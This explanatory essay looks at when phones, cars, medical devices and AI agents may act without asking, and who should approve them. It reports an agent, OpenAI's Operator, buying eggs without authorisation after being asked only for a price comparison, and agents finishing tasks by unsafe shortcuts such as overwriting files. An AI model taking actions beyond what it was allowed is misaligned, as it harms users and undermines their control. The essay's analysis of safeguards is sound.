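# Automatic actions by everyday AI and who should approve them

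## When a phone, car or service acts without asking

Call Screen on Google's Pixel phones can answer a call, ask who is calling and why, and decline the call if it detects spam. A new car in the European Union may cut its engine power when it reaches the speed limit. An insulin pump with a glucose sensor can adjust the dose it gives a person with diabetes. An AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in other services for a person, can fill a shopping basket and place the order.

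Each of these is an automatic action, meaning something a system does that changes a person's situation without that person approving it at the time. Often the person gave permission earlier, or someone else gave it. The person wearing the pump probably agreed to it with a clinician months before. A legislature approved what the car does, though the driver may not have. An automatic action's approver is whoever gives the permission that makes it legitimate, which can be a user, a clinician, a regulator, a court or a legislature. The action can also affect someone other than the user, called an affected third party, such as a caller whom the phone turns away.

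### From informing to enforcing

Systems differ in how much control they take from a person, and European car rules define the steps unusually precisely. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements for intelligent speed assistance, the equipment that helps drivers keep to the speed limit. An information function determines the limit and shows it to the driver. A warning function alerts the driver when the car exceeds it. A speed control function intervenes in the driving and "attempts to limit the speedometer speed to a stable speed" at or below the limit.

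Phone companies take similar steps. The *Consumer Guide* from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, describes companies that warn customers with a label such as "scam likely" on the caller display and companies that intervene by blocking the call.

Enforcing goes further, because the person cannot override the system. European speed control doesn't enforce the limit, since a driver can always override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Some call blocking is closer to enforcement, because American phone companies may block calls from invalid numbers without the customer's consent. But they must let customers opt out of blocking that uses an analysis of calling patterns to identify calls that seem unwanted.

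A person who receives information or a warning still decides what happens next, so only intervening and enforcing are properly called automatic actions. The line between warning and intervening is a little blurry, but a rough test is what happens if the person does nothing. After a beep, the car continues at the same speed, whereas it slows down if the system cuts power. The European rules also count a stiffer accelerator pedal as a warning, but by this test it is closer to an intervention, because the pedal rises unless the driver pushes harder.

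### Four reasons for surprise

A complaint that a device acted without asking can have any of four causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

A person may never have noticed a default setting. FCC rules let phone companies enrol customers in call blocking automatically, and a blocked call may go to voicemail, ring once, or produce no notice at all. Customers can opt out, but those who don't know about the blocking have no reason to look for the setting. Phone companies should tell customers about it at the start, keep a visible record of blocked calls, and make the setting easy to find. Apple's screening of text messages in iOS 26 is off by default, but according to Apple's *View conversations from unknown senders in Messages on your iPhone*, people who had an older filter on in iOS 18 find the new one on after they upgrade. They chose the older filter but not this exact function,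 so they need notice too.

The law requires some automatic functions. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, explained in *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021) that every new car sold in the EU would need speed assistance by 2024. Drivers can switch it off, but it must come back on at the next start, so the manufacturer cannot offer a permanent off switch and complaining to the dealer will not help. Drivers need to be told plainly that the law requires the function, and they need a way to reach the people who make the law. Well-organised groups, at least, already have one. ETSC says the EU also allows the most basic system, which only sounds a warning for a few seconds, because of strong and sustained pressure from the car industry.

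A third cause is that the system has misread the facts. The European Commission's regulation distinguishes the applicable speed limit, the legal maximum on a road, from the perceived speed limit, which the car works out from signs, signals and maps. To pass the road test, a system must determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance overall and at least 80% on each of three types of road. A compliant car may therefore have the wrong limit, or none, for up to 10% of the test distance.

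Even a driver who chose the speed-limiting function, understands it and likes it can lose power because the car acts on a speed limit that doesn't exist. This is a wrongful intervention, an automatic action that should not have happened. The driver needs a way to overrule it immediately, and somebody has to correct the map or the sign recognition afterwards.

When an automatic system misreads a phone call, much of the harm falls on the caller. Phone companies can wrongly block a legitimate business if its calling pattern resembles that of illegal robocalls, and the business cannot override the block itself. The FCC mostly advises the business to change its own behaviour, for example by placing fewer calls per minute, and to check with phone companies for complaints about its numbers. These callers need redress, meaning ways to contest or reverse a wrongful intervention or get compensation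 for it.

The fourth cause is overreach, where an AI agent does something that its user's request did not authorise. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to look for cheap eggs, and learned from a credit card alert that it had bought some. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives the price as $31.43 and describes the request as a price comparison. OpenAI's safeguard required Operator to ask the user before buying anything. OpenAI told the newspaper that Operator had made a mistake, and that the company was examining why the agent occasionally failed to ask.

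Fowler had given Operator the logins to grocery services, and those accounts held saved credit cards, so the agent could buy eggs even though it wasn't authorized to. Better notice wouldn't have helped much, because Fowler had no reason to expect a purchase. An override wouldn't have either, because Fowler had walked away from the computer. The remedy is a confirmation step that the agent cannot skip, plus a way to cancel the order or get the money back. The confirmation step is probably safer if it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement about when to ask.

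The causes can overlap. Suppose a European car misreads a sign and cuts power. The car has speed assistance because of the law, but it acted at that moment because of the misreading, and repealing the law would be an odd way to fix that error. When an action comes from an unnoticed default or a legal requirement, the system may be working exactly as its makers intended. In that case there is no bug to fix, and the dispute is about who had the right to decide.

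### Giving permission and taking it back

Permission can come just before an action or long before it.

- Per-action approval is permission that the system asks for each time, just before it acts. AARP, the American organisation for older people, tells its readers that ChatGPT's agent mode asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email.
- Standing permission covers a whole class of actions in advance, usually within limits. A driver who turns on the automatic speed limiter in a Polestar permits every cut in power that follows while it is on.
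- An opt-out default is a function that is on from the start and stays on unless the person turns it off. Automatic enrolment in call blocking is an example.

With either an opt-out default or standing permission, the system acts without asking. Standing permission means somebody decided to allow this, while an opt-out default shows only that the person didn't object, and perhaps not even that if they never knew about it.

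Users can also refuse in two ways. An override cancels one intervention but leaves the system on. In the Polestar, pressing the accelerator more firmly pauses the limiter until the car drops below the speed limit or the limit changes. Deactivation turns the system off for one trip or session, or permanently. European drivers, for example, can turn off speed assistance for the rest of a journey.

If users can turn a system off but can't override a single action, they must either put up with a mistake or give up the whole function. Annoyance can also lead them to give it up. ETSC cites research that audible speed warnings irritate drivers, which makes them more likely to switch the system off.

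### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Engineers have long used scales to arrange the different ways permission and refusal can combine. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the idea into a model meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. It stresses that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it.

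Several recent studies of AI agents use the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. It names each of the five levels after the role that remains for the user, and illustrates them all with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

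1. Operator. The user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on request, and it doesn't carry out its own suggestions until the user approves them.
2. Collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and both work. The user can edit the plan, keep some tasks, and take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise along the way. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking direct control.
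4. Approver. The agent contacts the user only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it lacks a password or needs a signature on a consequential step. The user can list beforehand which actions need approval.
5. Observer. The agent makes every decision. The user can read a log of its activity, and the only control is an emergency off switch.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks questions at both. Before writing the final report, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to approve or reject that choice. A hurried user can approve it without much thought, and Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open problems of level 4.

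At level 4, the agent has standing permission for most steps but needs approval each time it takes one of the few others. At level 5, it has standing permission for everything. An observer can deactivate the agent but can't override individual actions, so the only way to stop one mistake is to stop all of the agent's work.

The essay's main argument is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while a fairly weak one can run unattended on a simple task. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency but may run all day without supervision. Knowing that a model is good enough therefore doesn't settle whether a system may act alone, because the developer could still make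 it ask first.

Products on the market give this some support. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, with approval required for sensitive steps such as checkout, and Perplexity's browser Comet at levels 4 to 5, because it carries on without such checks once the user has started it. Almost all 30 agents rely on models from three families, so differences in model capability seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The evidence is limited because the researchers worked from public documents without testing how the agents behave, and because Feng co-wrote both the scale and the index.

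Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when it is measured. Feng and colleagues propose an evaluation in which an agent first tries a set of tasks alone, then with more and more help until it reaches a set success rate. An agent that succeeds alone is rated level 5. This rating reflects how little help the agent needs, which is close to capability, rather than how often its makers designed it to ask before acting. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will stop before a payment has to check that separately.

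A level is also a poor guide to what an agent will do on a given day. In a footnote, Feng and colleagues class OpenAI's Operator as a level 2 agent, where the user is a collaborator, but Fowler wasn't even an observer when it bought the eggs. Staufer and colleagues point out that a single chat window may range from answering questions at level 1 to acting on websites at level 4, so users may not foresee which request will have consequences outside the chat. They found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents that run autonomously had no documented stop option, though even level 5 calls for one.

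The role names can mislead too, because "consultant" describes nearly opposite arrangements on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, also describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" and "collaborator" refer to the AI. An AI consultant on that scale acts only when a human calls on it. On the Knight scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the lead.

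The term "approver" needs even more care, because the approver in the Knight scale is always the agent's user, and Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the request, "human or AI". One agent can therefore approve another's actions, so a product at level 4 does not guarantee that any person has agreed to anything. The five roles also leave out the legislature that requires a speed limiter, the clinician who prescribes a pump, and the caller who cannot get through.

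## Deciding whether the system should act, ask or do nothing

When a system isn't certain what its user wants, it can act anyway, ask first, or do nothing. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave a rule for choosing among these, and researchers still build on it for AI agents. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, applied the rule in LookOut, a program that read the email a person had open and estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it drafted an appointment, asked whether the person wanted one, or did nothing.

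### When acting is worth the risk

Horvitz's principle is that a system should act alone only if acting has a higher expected value for the user than not acting. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility *u*, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected values are:

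$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

$$EU(\text{not act}) = p\,u(\text{not act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{not act, unwanted})$$

Let *B* be the benefit of a right action, meaning how much better off the user is when the system does something wanted than when it does nothing. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong action, meaning how much worse off the user is when the system does something unwanted than when it does nothing. Acting is better when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

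$$p > \frac{C}{C+B}$$

Horvitz draws the two expected values as lines and puts the threshold where they cross, but he doesn't give this fraction. The same formula appears in medicine. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who proposed that a doctor should treat a patient once the probability of disease passes the threshold.

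For a hypothetical call screener, blocking a scam is worth 1, blocking a wanted call is worth −20, and letting a call ring is worth 0. The screener should block a call only if the probability of a scam is above 20/21, or about 0.952. At a probability of 0.9, it should let the phone ring, because blocking has an expected value of 0.9 − 2, or −1.1.

Only the ratio of the two numbers matters. The designer has to decide how many blocked scams would make up for one missed call from, say, a hospital, but doesn't have to put a monetary value on the missed call.

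### Asking as a third option

Horvitz adds a line to the same graph for asking the user, which is per-action approval. Asking is usually worse than acting if the user wanted the action, because it wastes a little time, but better if the user didn't. This normally produces two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting.

Suppose that asking the user lowers the payoff by 0.3 and that the user always answers correctly. If the call is a scam, the user says so and gains 1 − 0.3. If it isn't, the user takes the call and loses 0.3. If *p* is the probability that the call is a scam, the expected value of asking is therefore *p* − 0.3.

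| Probability of a scam | Let it ring | Ask | Block | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | −15.80 | Let it ring |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | −9.50 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | −1.10 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.37 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.79 | Block |

The screener should allow a call if the probability that it is unwanted is below 0.3, ask if the probability is between 0.3 and 0.985, and block the call if the probability is above 0.985. At 0.97, blocking is better than letting the phone ring, but asking is better than either. A designer who compares only acting and not acting will therefore automate too much.

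If *k* is the penalty for asking, the lower threshold is *k*/*B* and the upper one is 1 − *k*/*C*. Raising *C*, the penalty for wrongly blocking a call, from 20 to 100 moves the upper threshold to 0.997 and doesn't change the lower one. The range for asking shrinks as *k* rises and disappears once *k* reaches *BC*/(*B* + *C*), which is about 0.95 when *C* is 20.

People don't always answer correctly. Medical tests also make errors, and de Rooij and colleagues give formulas that include their error rates. Suppose a hurried user recognises 90% of scams when asked but also turns away 2% of wanted calls. With the same penalty for asking, the range narrows to between about 0.54 and 0.98. Asking helps less at both ends because an unreliable answer adds little when the system is already fairly sure.

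The timing of a question also matters, because a late check can mean more work to redo if something went wrong early on. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) models the placement of an agent's confirmation points as a scheduling problem. In its study of 48 people, 81% preferred confirmations along the way to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them. An agent may also be able to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out after how many failed searches an agent should ask a person. In one example, the agent asks at once if the burden of a question is set at 1.5 or less, after three failures if it is set at 8, and after six if it is set at 60. These models mostly treat the burden of each question as fixed, though people tire of repeated requests.

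### How common unwanted calls are

The rule uses the probability that a particular call is unwanted, which can't be read directly from the filter's accuracy. Suppose 20% of 10,000 calls are unwanted, and the filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks 1,900 unwanted calls and 80 wanted ones, so a blocked call has a 96% chance of being unwanted.

That is just above the 0.952 threshold, and blocking produces a net gain of 1,900 − 80 × 20, or 300. If the harm from a missed call is 25 instead of 20, the same filter produces a net loss of 100. The filter breaks even at 23.75, and probably no one can estimate the harm from a missed call that precisely.

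The result depends just as much on the share of calls that are unwanted. If only 10% are unwanted, the filter blocks 950 of them and 90 wanted calls. If blocking one wanted call does as much harm as blocking 20 unwanted calls does good, the net result is now −850, even though the filter's error rates are unchanged. A filter that helps customers on average can therefore harm a customer who gets few scam calls.

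Asking makes the decision much less sensitive to the share of calls that are unwanted. If the phone asks the user about every flagged call instead of blocking it, the gain is 1,306 when 20% of calls are unwanted and 638 when 10% are. In the first case, the user has to answer about 2,000 questions, and the calculation assumes that every answer is correct.

### Whether anyone can undo it

An effective undo makes a wrong action less harmful, which lowers the threshold for acting. If a blocked caller can leave a voicemail that the user hears within minutes, the harm from a mistaken block might be 2 instead of 20. The screener could then block calls when its confidence is above 0.85 instead of 0.985.

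However, many things that look reversible aren't. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes by how far someone can restore what was there before. Full restoration has three conditions:

- There is a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever has to restore it can already do so without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

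Blocking a call no longer meets the last condition once the caller has given up and called a different plumber. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure in the least reversible class, even when the software can delete the message, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after an agent's edit, they erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime. Merging the versions worked if the changes were in separate paragraphs, but the procedure could not resolve overlapping changes. Designers also have to provide for undo before the action happens. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies ways that agents fail their users, points out that undo works only if the operation was built to preserve what is needed to reverse it.

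*POLAR* (2026) goes further and describes a gate that vetoes an agent's action if there is no acceptable way to reverse it. This seems too strict as a general policy, since it would stop an email that the user plainly asked for. It also seems too lenient, since it would allow actions that can cause serious harm before anyone reverses them. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes don't replace judgements about severity or authorisation.

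### How much time there is

Urgency usually lowers the threshold for acting, because doing nothing becomes more harmful. De Rooij and colleagues report a study in which clinicians decided whether to treat hypothetical HIV patients for suspected tuberculosis. Their decisions implied a threshold of 79.6% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one.

Asking is also less useful when the reply is slow, because the harm may continue while the system waits. If the harm will be over before anyone could reply, the system can only act or do nothing, so the single threshold for acting applies again.

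When nothing is urgent, a system that does nothing now can act later with better information. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that extends Horvitz's approach to AI agents, includes this chance to act later in the value of staying silent. An agent that is 96% sure may still do better to wait if it will be 99% sure in a minute. LookOut used a simpler kind of waiting. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long emails before they wanted their calendar, so the program delayed its offer longer for longer messages.

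The tuberculosis research also shows that people don't necessarily agree with the formula. For the form of the disease in which a microscope finds no bacteria in the patient's sputum, calculated thresholds are around 2–3%, but most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors count a death they cause as worse than a death they fail to prevent. Designers of automatic systems also have to decide whether harm from a wrongful intervention counts for more than equal harm from doing nothing. If they decide it does, they should put a higher number on *C* and probably say so openly.

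### When permission is a limit

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails and change files, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. Demand for approval was highest, at 4.65 out of 5, for drafting and sending an email to a professor. It was lower for checking which version of an assignment to submit, although that task had higher stakes.

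Pochampally and colleagues conclude that whether an action is both irreversible and visible to others matters more than its stakes alone. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because in the assignment task the agent only gave advice and never submitted anything. They have stronger evidence for their other finding, that students regretted the agent acting without showing them the action first, even when they rated the result as successful.

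A simple way to include permission in the rule is to reduce the benefit of a right action when nobody has approved it. Tang and colleagues object that a large enough benefit could then outweigh the lack of permission. In their model, the system records what the user has actually permitted, and only verified consent can change the record. An agent that infers from someone's behaviour that they would be willing still has no permission, though it may ask for it. Tang and colleagues also exclude any action whose probability of severe harm exceeds a fixed limit, however good it looks on average.

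Treating permission as a limit seems right for actions like the egg purchase by OpenAI's Operator. Fowler had asked for a price comparison, so the agent would have lacked permission to buy the eggs even if it had been 99% sure that he would be happy with them. The expected-value rule is more useful for choosing among actions that the user has already allowed.

### When the probabilities are wrong

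The thresholds are of little use unless the system's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the calls it rates as 90% likely to be scams are scams. If the screener reports a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9, it blocks the call, which has an expected value of −1.1, even though asking has an expected value of 0.6.

AI agents have been badly overconfident on at least some tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the probability that finished solutions to 100 programming tasks were correct. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% on average when the true rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 61% against 27%. Newer models may do better. An agent that acts alone also needs to estimate well whether the user wants the work done, which was Horvitz's question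 and which this study did not test.

Developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling an AI system's confidence estimates against past results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this because it found that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking but too high to read as a probability. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling removed almost all of the average error in GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates. But rescaling can't add information, and the model's estimates were only slightly better than chance at telling good solutions from bad ones. In the earlier example, a call screener that gave every call a 20% chance of being a scam would be perfectly calibrated but would never block anything.

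Training can improve both properties. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its tasks. In a simulated household, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. A gap near 0.12 is still far too wide for a decision that depends on whether a probability is above or below 0.985. Using a high threshold for acting alone requires evidence from cases close to that threshold, which an average over all cases doesn't provide.

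### Classifying app actions by their effects

A system also has to know what a tap or click will do. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) classifies the effects of actions in phone apps. The researchers, most of them at Apple, refined the classification in workshops with 12 experts and presented it at a conference in March 2025. The final version has 10 general categories and 35 specific ones. Six of the general categories bear directly on how serious a mistake would be.

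| Category | Example | Bearing on the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | An app lets people retract a message for two minutes | Cost is lower only if someone notices in time |
| Roll-back effects | Cancelling an order sends further emails | Some cost remains after the undo |
| Impact on other users | Sharing a contact's details without consent | Some cost falls on someone else |
| Dependence on circumstances | Logging in to a bank from abroad triggers extra checks | The same action costs more in some situations |
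| Verification | A phone command to stop watering the garden may fail unnoticed | The mistake may stay hidden until the water bill arrives |
| Scope over time | A screenshot of card details stays on the phone | Much of the cost may come later |

The researchers then asked 15 people to record actions in commonly used apps that they would feel uncomfortable leaving to an AI agent. Trained annotators rated the impact of each action as minimal, moderate or significant. An agent could carry out minimal actions automatically, should confirm or summarise moderate ones first, and should leave significant ones, such as permanently deleting an account, to the user. Of the 209 complete recordings, 26.8% were minimal, 49.3% moderate and 23.9% significant. These shares don't describe ordinary phone use, because the participants were looking for consequential actions.

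The levels resemble Horvitz's thresholds but leave out the probability that the user wants the action, because each recording came with a description of the user's intent. They are closer to a rating of *C*. They also include handing the task back to the user, which was not an option in the call example.

The best of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-4, chose the same impact level as the annotators 58.37% of the time. The models often overestimated the impact of harmless actions. GPT-4, for example, rated clearing an empty calculator history as significant. An agent with that tendency would ask for approval far too often. People also found some categories difficult. The first two annotators agreed on the overall level for 95% of actions but on reversibility for only 55.5%. Waghmare and Sufi also had trouble rating reversibility. One of them reviewed 148 of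 their own draft ratings with AI help and kept only 75.

Models have since become better at judging single actions. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) labelled 4,939 actions on real websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Leading models at the time classified less than 60% of actions correctly. A small model trained on the labels reached 80%, but still missed about a quarter of the high-risk actions. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) found that the best general model they tested correctly classified 79.9% of proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe.

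The guards didn't help much in practice. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also ran an agent on 45 tasks that it could finish either safely or by an unsafe shortcut, such as overwriting other files. The agent finished 17 tasks (37.8%) unsafely without a guard and 15 (33.3%) with the best guard.

These results are another reason to give an agent a fixed list of when to ask, at least for actions whose effects a designer can foresee, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people. Waghmare and Sufi's system works this way, and treats any action not on its list as irreversible. In recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent tasks, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. A much simpler policy of asking before any change, but not before reading, would have led to 1,895 questions. The nine extra questions seem worthwhile, because the system would have stopped the harmful action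 in all 29 recorded attacks, while the simpler policy would have stopped it in 18.

### Whose costs count

Horvitz measures the value of an action "for the user". That was reasonable for LookOut, because a wrong guess only put an unwanted calendar on the user's own screen. LookOut users could also set the utilities or thresholds themselves, which a caller blocked by someone else's system cannot do.

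Suppose the harm of 20 from a wrongly blocked call is 5 to the user and 15 to the caller. If only the user counts, blocking is better than letting the phone ring when the probability of a scam is above 5/6, or about 0.83, instead of above 0.952. A call with a 0.9 probability of being a scam is worth blocking if only the user counts, but not if the caller counts too.

In the example with 10,000 calls, the users gain 1,500 from the filter and the wanted callers lose 1,200, which leaves the overall gain of 300. If each blocked caller loses 20 instead of 15, the overall gain becomes a loss of 100, but the users still gain 1,500. A phone company that looks only at its customers' benefit would see no reason to change anything. The formula works with either total, so someone has to decide whether to count the callers' losses before calculating a threshold.

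## Deciding who must approve

A regulator has more reason than a phone company to consider the harm to callers blocked by a call filter, so whether the filter's threshold reflects that harm may depend on who approves the threshold.

Eight kinds of approver are plausible for everyday systems. Any of them can give an empty approval, which is approval in form only because nobody with the right to decide has really considered the action.

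| Approver | Can authorise | Knows best | Conflict of interest | Approval is empty when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Effects on their own money, time, data and body | Their own wishes and circumstances | May ignore costs to others | They didn't notice the request or couldn't refuse |
| Owner | How others use their property | What the device is for | May want control over the user | The action goes beyond the property, for example into a borrower's private messages |
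| Affected third party | Effects on themselves | What a mistake would cost them | May object to a justified action, as a scammer would | Nobody told them what they were agreeing to |
| Manufacturer or service | Design choices within what others have allowed | How the system works and fails | Sales, costs and avoiding blame | Nobody outside the company has agreed |
| Professional | Actions within their competence, normally with the client's consent | The evidence and the individual case | Fees and commercial ties | They sign whatever the system proposes |
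| Regulator | Products and practices within its legal powers | Results across many users | Industry pressure and reliance on companies' data | The product changes after the test |
| Court | Measures against particular people after a hearing | The facts that the parties present | May defer to official systems | It can't examine how the system reached its result |
| Legislature | Rules that bind everyone, within the constitution | Public priorities | Lobbying and revenue from fines | The text leaves the decisive choice to a programmer |

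The manufacturer usually knows the most about a system, but it can't give itself permission to act on other people. Owners have authority within fairly narrow limits. A company that owns a delivery van can cap the van's speed, and its drivers have to accept that, but owning the van doesn't entitle the company to read the drivers' messages.

Many systems need several approvers. For an insulin pump, a regulator can judge whether the device is safe enough to sell, and a clinician can judge whether it suits a particular patient. Neither can decide for a competent patient whether to wear it. None of these approvals determines who is legally liable for a mistake.

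### What makes consent valid

The usual argument for asking the user is that consent protects autonomy. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) develops this argument for AI agents. Consent can legitimize an action that would otherwise infringe someone's autonomy, as when it turns stealing into borrowing. Singh wants agents to work out, while they are running, whose consent they need, because a designer can't foresee every situation.

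Singh collects the conditions for valid consent from law and philosophy and sorts them into three groups:

- Objective conditions. The person communicates consent in a way that others can observe, and nobody coerces them.
- Subjective conditions. The person is mentally fit, pays attention, and understands and intends what they are agreeing to. Their beliefs about the relevant facts are true and complete.
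- Practical conditions. The law allows this person to consent, for example because they are old enough, and whoever wants the consent neither dominates nor misleads them.

A customer whose phone company automatically enrols them in call blocking hasn't communicated anything, so they haven't agreed to it. Clicking "I agree" does communicate something, but most people who click haven't read the terms and couldn't negotiate them if they had. Singh criticises "notice and choice" for this reason. Under this doctrine, which dates from the early days of computer privacy, a company need only disclose what it does with people's information and ask them to agree. People can't work out how companies will combine and analyse that information, so their agreement is weak evidence that they approve of how it will be used.

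The conditions are too strict if taken literally, because no customer has complete beliefs about a call filter, and neither do most of the engineers who built it. A more workable test is whether the person knows the facts that would probably change their answer. For call blocking, one such fact is that a blocked call may leave no trace.

Philosophers also disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication. The difference matters when a child picks up a parent's phone and taps "allow". The phone company has received a message of consent, but the parent never agreed. Singh uses the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongness and culpability. On this view, an action is wrong if it causes harm without the necessary mental consent, but the person acting is culpable only if they don't believe they have it. The company may have wronged the parent without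 being culpable, so the parent should be able to reverse the action even if the company doesn't deserve punishment.

Opt-out defaults raise an old problem in political philosophy. John Locke held that governments need the consent of the governed, but that people consent tacitly just by living in a country. Singh cites Pitkin's objection that this makes consent meaningless, because people who consent and people who don't end up under the same laws. Pitkin thought the better question was whether a government deserves obedience. Similarly, it seems that whoever imposes an automatic system people can't realistically refuse should defend it on its merits instead of describing silence as consent.

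### People whom nobody can ask

Singh writes that, ideally, anyone an action might harm should consent to it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent should get the consent of its user Alice's friends before posting a photo of her with them. This is practical because there are only a few friends and the agent can reach them. A driver who speeds through a town can't consent to the danger on behalf of the pedestrians, and nobody can find and ask them all beforehand.

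Requiring approval from everyone affected would also give each of them a veto. A call filter harms scammers, but few people would say it needs their permission. So an approver first has to decide which effects a person has a right to refuse, and consent alone can't settle that. A scammer has no claim to make anyone's phone ring, but a hospital with urgent results seems to have some claim not to be blocked by a careless filter, even though the phone belongs to someone else.

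Leaving the driver in control of speed exposes pedestrians to a risk they haven't agreed to, just as a speed limiter restricts a driver who may not have agreed to it. Requiring consent from everyone affected would rule out cars both with and without limiters.

The main reason for giving the decision to a legislature is that it can bind drivers who would refuse, and pedestrians get to vote for it too. One drawback is that its rules are coarse. Unless somebody adds an exception, a speed limit is the same for a driver who is late for lunch and one whose passenger is bleeding. Some pedestrians, such as children and visitors, also can't vote.

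### Experts with something to sell

Experts know more about the technology than most users or legislators, but a technical decision left to them can contain a commercial one. Baseball is a low-stakes, well-documented example. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) studies how Major League Baseball (MLB) spent seven years automating a single judgement, whether a pitch passes through the strike zone. The rulebook defines the zone as a box over home plate whose top and bottom depend on the batter's stance.

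The automated system uses a different zone, a flat plane at the middle of the plate that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. MLB made some of the changes because its cameras couldn't reliably locate the right points on a crouching batter. Other changes preserved custom. A curveball that clips the edge of the box is officially a strike, but umpires rarely call it one, and they warned that nobody would believe a system that did.

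MLB also had a business reason. Fans wanted more action, so the league looked for a zone that would lead to fewer strikeouts and walks. It didn't find one, because a smaller zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks. The final setting slightly lowered the strikeout rate in testing. Spectators couldn't tell from the figure of 53.5% that entertainment was one of the considerations. One fan described the system as "99% accurate", although MLB had no official performance figures. Fans based their confidence on the animation that the stadium shows after each disputed pitch. Wang and colleagues interviewed only 11 fans, found through their own contacts, so other fans may be more sceptical.

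Major League Baseball asked the people affected how much umpiring to automate. In its 2024 survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred a challenge system, in which umpires make the calls and teams can appeal some of them to a machine. Another 38% wanted umpires alone, and 8% wanted the machine to make every call. Among fans, the shares were 47%, 30% and 23%. A developer who compared the methods only on accuracy would not have learned of these preferences. The league adopted the challenge system for the 2026 season.

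Even when experts chose a number, an approver outside the company should ask what they were trying to achieve with it and who gains if it changes. Public bodies need the same scrutiny. Philadelphia earned $17 million in fines from red-light cameras in 2013, and such revenue gives a city a reason to prefer strict settings.

### Programmers as lawmakers

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much a programmer decides when turning a simple law into software. For their paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, 52 programmers each independently wrote a program to issue mock speeding tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks.

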